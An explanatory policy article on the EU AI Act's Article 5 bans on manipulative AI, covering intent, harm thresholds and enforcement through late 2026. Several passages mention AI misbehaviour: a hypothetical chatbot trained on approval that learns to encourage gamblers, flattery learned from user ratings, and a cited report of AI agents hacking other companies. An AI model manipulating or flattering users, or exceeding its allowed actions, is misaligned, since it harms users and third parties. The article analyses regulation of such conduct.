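Article 5 of the AI Act is a direct attempt to restrain companies. Its first relevant ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

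The second ban is on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or circumstances. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this ban also requires a distortion of behaviour and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, so it might cover an app that openly steers people in serious debt towards ruinous loans.

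Lawyers have disagreed about whether a company must mean to do harm. The word "purposefully" suggests that it must, and Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) took the view that the company supplying or using the system has to intend significant harm. But the European Commission's broader reading fits the text better, because the first ban applies to systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, one of the Act's introductory notes, uses similar words, and its full text, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that intention is not necessary.

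On the broader reading, a company that trained a chatbot on users' approval could break the law by releasing it after it had learned to encourage gamblers, even if nobody at the company wanted this. Recital 29 makes some allowance for outside factors that a company could not control or reasonably foresee. A company would find it difficult to use this defence for flattery learned from users' ratings, since OpenAI and several research teams have described the problem publicly.

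The harm threshold could exclude many milder cases. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and explains that regulators should consider how severe the harm is and its context. Recital 29 also includes harm that builds up over time, so a year of poor sleep and worsening depression might count even if a few bad nights don't. A regulator would still need evidence that the feed caused the harm, which researchers have found very hard to establish.

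The law is less clear on small harms to many people. A feed that took five minutes' sleep a night from ten million users might do more damage in total than one that ruined a single person's health. The ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", but a regulator might struggle to argue that losing five minutes each is significant. This is a serious gap if the main danger from AI is its reach, since an optimising system can gain a great deal from small losses to many people.

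The European Commission's guidelines may help with such cases, but *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that would be €7 billion. A fine this large could outweigh the profit from a manipulative feature if the company expected a regulator to find it.

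Enforcement of the EU AI Act's Article 5 bans started after the bans took effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the start date as August 2025, but a European Commission review gives it as 2 August 2026 and adds that countries were still choosing their national authorities. The Forum had found no announced action under any of the bans about a year after they took effect.

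Responsibility for enforcing the AI Act now depends on who built the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office handles AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. It would therefore handle ChatGPT or TikTok's feed. A small companion app that uses another company's model would normally fall to a national authority, which may have less money and expertise.

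The AI Office has been active on other subjects. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, about model safety and security and copyright. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, October 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. No case under the ban on manipulation seems to have become public by early December.

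Other parts of the Act could also help. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since August, though such labels did little to protect people in experiments. Companies with the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale "harmful manipulation". That duty could lead regulators to ask for tests before anyone proves that a particular user was harmed.

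A newer ban in Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, addresses unintended effects more precisely. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the company lacks adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for manipulation, a regulator could test a companion app with a few thousand simulated goodbyes and ask what the company had done to prevent any manipulative replies. The rule would not stop scam syndicates, which already break fraud laws and are unlikely to cooperate with EU regulators.
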